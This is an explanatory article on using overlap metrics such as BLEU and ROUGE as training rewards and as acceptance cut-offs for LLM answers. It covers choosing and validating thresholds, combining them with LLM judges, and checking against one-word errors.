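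| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward improved all three models and worked slightly better than the reward model on Llama. Random rewards did not produce similar gains, so BLEU must have contributed useful information. But imitating the same references worked at least as well on both Qwen models.

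Training with BLEU raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the creative tasks in one of the tests from 51.3 to 66.7, and training with the reward model raised it to 67.2. Rewarding overlap might be expected to harm creative writing, because a single reference is only one of many good answers. The smaller Qwen model did somewhat worse with BLEU than with the reward model (58.4 compared with 61.5), while Llama did better (66.4 compared with 63.3).

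Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which training method produced each one. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because both raters were co-authors, ties counted in BLEU's favor, and the raters agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.34).

### Why a good ranking signal can fail as a pass mark

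Chang and colleagues give the BLEU scores for two of their Chatbot Arena examples. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. Another asked whether some investment advice was fraudulent and wanted the reply in JSON, a structured data format.

| Request | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| World population in two languages | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Verdict on investment advice, in JSON | 0.087 | 0.027 |

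BLEU gives the preferred answer a higher score than the other answer in both pairs. But a cut-off of 0.5 rejects all four answers, and no other cut-off accepts both preferred answers and rejects the other two, because the worse answer about population scores higher than the preferred answer about investment.

The reason is that a BLEU score depends on the question as well as the answer. Some questions leave little choice of wording, and some references happen to be close in length and style to what models write. As a simplified model, suppose that

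score = b + g

where b depends on the question and its reference, and g depends on how good the answer is. Two answers to the same question have the same b, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. A cut-off compares the whole sum with a fixed number. If b varies more between questions than g varies between good and bad answers, the cut-off mostly sorts the questions.

The training method in BLEUBERI removes b in the same way. For each request, the program subtracts the average score of the eight answers from each answer's score and divides the result by their standard deviation:

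advantage = (score − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Adding the same amount to all eight scores does not change the training signal. Answers that score between 0.02 and 0.09 would give the same signal if each scored 0.70 higher, but a cut-off of 0.7 would then accept all of them instead of none.

Scoring errors also matter less in training than in an acceptance test. The program scored 40,000 answers, eight for each of 5,000 requests, so a wrong comparison on one request had little effect on the final model. In an acceptance test, each error misjudges an answer that someone may use. RECOM illustrates the difference, since real answers outscored mismatched ones on average but still fell far below the usual cut-offs.

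A user's preference also doesn't show that an answer is correct. A user can prefer one of two wrong answers, and a higher BLEU score for that answer still counts as a success. Similarly, in the translation results, the better of two translations may still contain a serious error.

### Tasks in which the wording matters

These objections are all weaker when an answer's correctness depends partly on its wording. Microsoft recommends overlap scores "when exact token overlap is the criterion."

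This rule is sensible, but Microsoft's first example, translation, is an odd choice because a good translation can be worded in many ways. The list format studied by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran is a better example because most of the items were names, dates and numbers, which models rarely paraphrase.

If every word is mandatory, however, an exact comparison is better than an overlap score. Suppose a bank's assistant must include the sentence "Past performance is not a reliable indicator of future results." If the model leaves out "not," the sentence still gets a BLEU score of 0.71 and passes a cut-off of 0.7. A program that searches the answer for the exact sentence would catch the error.

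Overlap scores are more useful when the output should stay close to a template but small departures are acceptable. Suppose a delivery company expects this message:

"Thank you for your order. Parcel 4417 will arrive on 12 May. Please keep this message for your records."

| Candidate | BLEU | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The same message | 1.00 | pass |
| "Thanks for ordering from us. You can expect parcel 4417 on 12 May." | 0.14 | fail |
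| The message without its last sentence | 0.56 | fail |
| The message with "21 May" instead of "12 May" | 0.87 | pass |

If the company requires its standard text, the first three verdicts are right. BLEU detects that the model has rewritten the message or left out a sentence, and the developer can see exactly which words are missing. The last verdict is wrong, and this error is the most serious one for the customer. A program can avoid it by extracting the parcel number and date, checking that they match the order exactly, and using BLEU only for the wording around them.

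## How to set a cut-off, check it and combine it with other tests

To choose a cut-off, a team needs a sample of its own model's answers that people have marked as correct or wrong. It can then count the errors that each possible cut-off would make and weigh them by how serious they are. The team may find that no cut-off is good enough, or that it can rely on the score only when it is very high or very low and needs a judge model or a person to decide the rest.

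### Labeling a sample of real answers

The team first writes down what "correct" means, because borderline answers are common. In *Can LLMs Narrate Tabular Data?*, Singh, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied prose answers that models write from database results. To count as correct, an answer had to include everything relevant in the result, add nothing the result didn't support, and be readable. One model wrote that a client with payment status "A" was "doing well with payments." The annotators marked this wrong because it relied on a guess about what "A" meant. Without a rule about guesses, another annotator might have accepted it.

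The sample should be a random selection of answers to real questions, including low-scoring ones, and the annotators should not see the scores. At least two people should label some of the same answers, to show how consistent the labels are. Singh and colleagues' annotators agreed 83% of the time.

### Counting errors and weighing their costs

Suppose a team labels 200 answers and finds 160 correct and 40 wrong. All the numbers here are invented. The table shows the errors at several cut-offs and their total penalty, counting 1 for each false rejection and 1, 10 or 30 for each false acceptance.

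| Cut-off | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total cost (1) | Total cost (10) | Total cost (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 40 | 40 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 30 | **38** | 308 | 908 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 18 | 50 | 212 | 572 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 10 | 66 | 156 | 356 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 4 | 100 | **136** | 216 |
| 0.7 | 136 | 1 | 137 | 146 | 166 |
| Reject everything | 160 | 0 | 160 | 160 | **160** |

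If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally harmful, the best cut-off is 0.1, which is barely better than accepting every answer. If a false acceptance is 10 times as harmful, the best cut-off is 0.5. If it is 30 times as harmful, the best choice is to reject every answer, so the team should not use the score to accept answers.

The same result follows from a simple rule. If an answer is correct with probability P, accepting it costs (1 − P) × (cost of a false acceptance) on average, and rejecting it costs P × (cost of a false rejection). Accepting is cheaper when

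P > cost of a false acceptance / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

If accepting a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the team should accept an answer only when its probability of being correct, P, is above 10/11, or 91%. For scores between 0.5 and 0.7, the sample has 40 correct answers and 3 wrong ones (93% correct), so the team should accept answers in that range. For scores between 0.3 and 0.5, it has 40 correct and 6 wrong (87%), so the team should reject them.

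*Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, a guide for practitioners, recommends plotting the score distributions of correct and wrong answers together, which makes it easier to see whether a good cut-off exists. If many answers of both kinds have similar scores, moving the cut-off by only 0.05 can change the error rates a lot. According to the guide, n-gram scores always have this problem, but it shows no data for them. The lists of names and dates that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran studied are an exception, so the plot is worth checking for each task.

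Labeling mistakes also distort these counts, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for LLM judges. In the example, 4 of the 40 wrong answers pass at a cut-off of 0.5, a rate of 10%. If the annotators had mistakenly marked 8 correct answers as wrong, and 3 of those had passed, the rate would seem to be 7 of 48, or about 15%.

### The same cut-off with a better or worse model

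With a cut-off of 0.5, the invented test accepts 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows the results when the team applies it to 1,000 new answers from a good model and from a poor one, assuming these two rates stay the same.

| Correct answers out of 1,000 | Accepted in total | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Share of accepted answers that are correct | Correct but rejected |
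|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 340 | 320 | 20 | 94% | 480 |
| 300 | 190 | 120 | 70 | 63% | 180 |

A pass on the same test is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the model is usually wrong. The 94% for the better model also doesn't account for the 480 of 800 correct answers that the test rejects.

The pass rate itself is a poor estimate of accuracy. The better model is right 80% of the time but passes 34% of the time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relationship for LLM judges, and it holds for any test with a yes-or-no verdict:

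pass rate = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For the better model, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.80, or 80%. The correction is sensitive to measurement errors when the test accepts correct and wrong answers at similar rates, because the denominator is then small. For the poorer model, the formula gives an accuracy of 30%, but it would give 16% if the team had wrongly measured the false-acceptance rate as 15% instead of 10%.

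### Allowing for chance in the sample

A rate of 90% measured on 100 answers has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or about 6 percentage points. The false-acceptance rate is often less certain because it depends only on the wrong answers, and a good model produces few of them. In the invented sample, 4 of the 40 wrong answers were accepted, which is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 23%. For the poorer model in the table, the share of accepted answers that are correct could therefore be from 43% to 81%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations with LLM judges usually give a single figure without such an interval.

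Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one adds another error, because that cut-off may have done best partly by luck. The usual remedy is to choose the cut-off using one part of the labeled answers and measure its error rates on the rest.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how much a more cautious choice helps. They used JEV, a fast and cheap judging model that gives a probability with each verdict, and sent its less certain cases to GPT-6. The task was to set the probability above which JEV's verdict would stand, while losing no more than 2 percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. They compared two rules:

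- The simple rule picks the cheapest threshold whose measured loss is at most 2 points.
- The cautious rule picks the cheapest threshold whose loss is at most 2 points even at the pessimistic end of its margin of error.

On 100 labeled pairs of answers, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly 2 points, which satisfied the simple rule. But the true loss could plausibly have been as large as 4.3 points, so the cautious rule gave a threshold of 0.95, which lost nothing on those pairs. In simulations, the simple rule led to a loss of more than 2 points 40% to 50% of the time. The cautious rule did so about 5% of the time with roughly 100 labels. With cautiously chosen thresholds, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy on 570 new pairs, but it sent 74% of them to GPT-6.

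The same caution applies to an overlap score. Suppose the team in the example wants to be 95% sure that at most 10% of wrong answers pass. With only 40 wrong answers in its sample, it needs a cut-off that none of them reaches. Even then, the true pass rate could be as high as 7%. If one passes, as at a cut-off of 0.7, that upper limit rises to 11%, and the team would have to label more wrong answers before it could accept anything.

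Other studies have also found that thresholds often do worse on new data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) repeatedly split its data in half, chose thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. On the six datasets where a two-stage system could in principle match the best single judge at lower cost, it did so on only 46% to 64% of the test halves.

### Repeating the check after a change

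If the team corrects its references or changes the tokenizer, it can keep the old labels and rescore the same answers automatically in seconds, as long as the definition of a correct answer stays the same. Changing the model or the prompt changes the answers, so people have to label a new sample.

Assuming that a test has the same error rates for a new model is risky. Fiedler tested two LLM judges on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each judge's score was the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Overlap scores have the same problem, partly because their best cut-offs depend on how wordy the model is.

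### Two thresholds instead of one

A single cut-off passes or fails every answer, including those in the score range where correct and wrong answers overlap. With two thresholds, answers above the upper one pass, answers below the lower one fail, and an LLM judge or a person decides the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, describes a system in which such a model scores every answer and an LLM judge evaluates only the uncertain ones. The system reportedly cut costs by 70% to 80% and lost less than 2% in accuracy.

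The thresholds again depend on the losses assigned to reviews and errors. Suppose the loss is 1 for reviewing an answer, 2 for a false rejection and 20 for a false acceptance. Accepting without review then has a lower expected loss than reviewing if fewer than 5% of the answers at a given score are wrong, and rejecting without review does if fewer than half are correct. In the invented sample, this means accepting at 0.7 and above (24 correct, 1 wrong) and rejecting below 0.1 (8 correct, 10 wrong).

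People would then review the other 157 answers. Adding 20 for the one false acceptance and 16 for the eight false rejections gives a weighted total of 157 + 20 + 16 = 193, compared with 200 for reviewing everything. If one more of the 25 accepted answers were wrong, the total would exceed 200. Two thresholds are therefore better than reviewing everything only if the score is reliable at its extremes and many answers fall there.

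### Combo-Eval

Singh and colleagues built a test of this kind, called Combo-Eval, for their prose answers. Four models each answered the same 165 questions, and people marked all 660 answers as acceptable or not. The researchers used GPT-4o's 165 answers to choose the thresholds and the other 495 to test them.

The overlap score is ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. With human-written references, the rule is:

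1. If recall is above 0.9, accept the answer.
2. If recall is above 0 and at most 0.1, reject it.
3. Otherwise, ask an LLM judge whether the answer holds the same information as the reference.

Under the published formula, an answer with a recall of exactly 0 also goes to the judge. The researchers set the thresholds by searching for the values with the highest macro F1, which averages how well a test identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Macro F1 does not account for how serious each kind of error is.

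The table compares Combo-Eval with its two parts used alone, with GPT-4o as the judge. The ROUGE-only test had a single cut-off of 0.45.

| Method | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with people | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall alone | 10% | 53% | 78.5% | 69.7 |
| LLM judge alone | 7% | 34% | 85.8% | 80.7 |
| Combo-Eval | 11% | 29% | 85.1% | 80.9 |

Combo-Eval performed about as well as the judge alone. It accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones. The upper threshold can only add acceptances, so the lower one must have rejected some wrong answers and some correct ones that the judge would have accepted.

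Combo-Eval raised macro F1 by an average of 1.8 points across 15 judges, but the benefit depended on the judge. GPT-4.1 nano, a weak judge, improved from 75.7 to 82.0, while Llama 3.3 70B, the best judge, fell from 84.6 to 83.9. With a good judge, the thresholds are worth adding only to reduce cost.

Singh and colleagues report that Combo-Eval avoided 61% of the judge calls, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. Median recall was 0.86 for correct answers, below the upper threshold, and 0.47 for wrong answers, far above the lower threshold. If these medians describe the test answers, fewer than half of each group should have skipped the judge.

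When the program had no human-written references and compared each answer with the question and the database result instead, the saving was only 24%. The upper threshold was 0.87, and the lower range was 0.05 to 0.1. This version is useful for live questions because it needs no reference answer, but agreement with people also dropped, to 84.0%.

The ROUGE cut-off alone ranked the three test models in the same order as people did, but it gave accuracies of 79%, 80% and 81%, compared with 65%, 75% and 78% when people judged the answers. Because it accepted more than half of the wrong answers, it overestimated the weakest model's accuracy the most.

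### Near-copies with one wrong word

The weakness of any automatic pass is that it can accept an answer that copies the reference except for a wrong name or number. One 21-word correct answer in Singh and colleagues' paper gives the sum in a client's account after a certain transaction, then adds, "The owner of this account is a man." If this were the reference and a model wrote "woman" or gave a different sum, 20 of the 21 words would still match. Recall would be 0.95, so Combo-Eval would accept the answer without sending it to the judge. The same is true for any single wrong word if the reference has at least 11 words, all of them different. Inserting "not" into an otherwise identical answer would leave recall at 1.

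BLEU has the same weakness. The table shows the scores of a candidate that differs from its reference by one word, if all the words are different:

| Words in the reference | BLEU, wrong word in the middle | BLEU, wrong word at the end | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, show that BLEU approaches 1 as the text shared by the candidate and the reference gets longer, no matter how wrong the rest is. ROUGE, METEOR and ChrF do the same. In a test they cite, models had to update outdated texts, and copying the old text scored 77.4 out of 100 on ROUGE. Their score removes the text that the original document, the reference and the candidate have in common, then compares what is left. This suits editing tasks but not question-and-answer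 tests, which have no original document.

Raising the upper threshold doesn't solve the problem of near-copies that contain an error, because a correct paraphrase will usually fail long before a near-copy does. A more sophisticated metric may also miss the error. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that none of the metrics it tested detected swapped names.

To measure how often the cut-off misses small errors that change an answer's meaning, a team can take 100 correct answers that pass, change one name, number or date in each or add a "not," and count how many still pass. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of writing with language models, suggests further cases, such as changing 273 K to 298 K or replacing "competitive" with "state-of-the-art." Only the labeled sample can show how often the model itself makes such errors.

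If many altered answers pass, a program can check the names, numbers, dates and negations separately, as with the delivery message, and send any mismatch to the judge. This check needs testing too. *REBEAL* describes a program that used clues such as digits and capital letters to look for name errors in passages people had already marked as wrong. It found all 21 name errors in English-to-Russian translations but none of the 55 in another set.

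### UniQL's acceptance rule

An automatic check can accept a database query based on what it returns instead of how it is worded. For *UniQL*, Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026) needed correct versions of 1,534 queries in 15 other dialects of SQL, since database systems such as Oracle and MySQL differ in their functions and syntax. They copied the databases into each system so they could run every translated query and compare its result with the original's.

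A translation passes automatically only if it runs and the results match. Duplicate rows must match too, and if the query asks for a particular order, the rows must be in that order. For example, a query for every customer's city might return Oslo, Oslo and Bergen, while a faulty translation returns Oslo and Bergen. UniQL rejects this translation, but some earlier benchmarks used comparisons that ignore duplicates and would accept it.

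A mismatch leads to another attempt instead of a final rejection:

1. A conventional program translates the query using fixed rules.
2. If the result doesn't match, GPT-5-mini translates it, then gets up to three chances to correct its version after seeing the error or the mismatch.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns recurring failures into new translation rules for further attempts.
4. Two people independently review each remaining case, rewrite the query if necessary and settle any disagreement by discussion.

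Gao and colleagues accept that the automatic check will reject some correct translations, for instance because two database systems may order tied rows differently. In this design, a false rejection only leads to another attempt or more work for a reviewer, while a false acceptance would put a wrong query into the benchmark. The conventional program handled most queries for MySQL, but Hive and Teradata needed more help from models and people.

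Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can still accept a wrong query whose result matches by chance. People review only the cases that fail the automatic check, so they never see these matches. To find out how common they are, a team would also have to review a random sample of the queries that passed.
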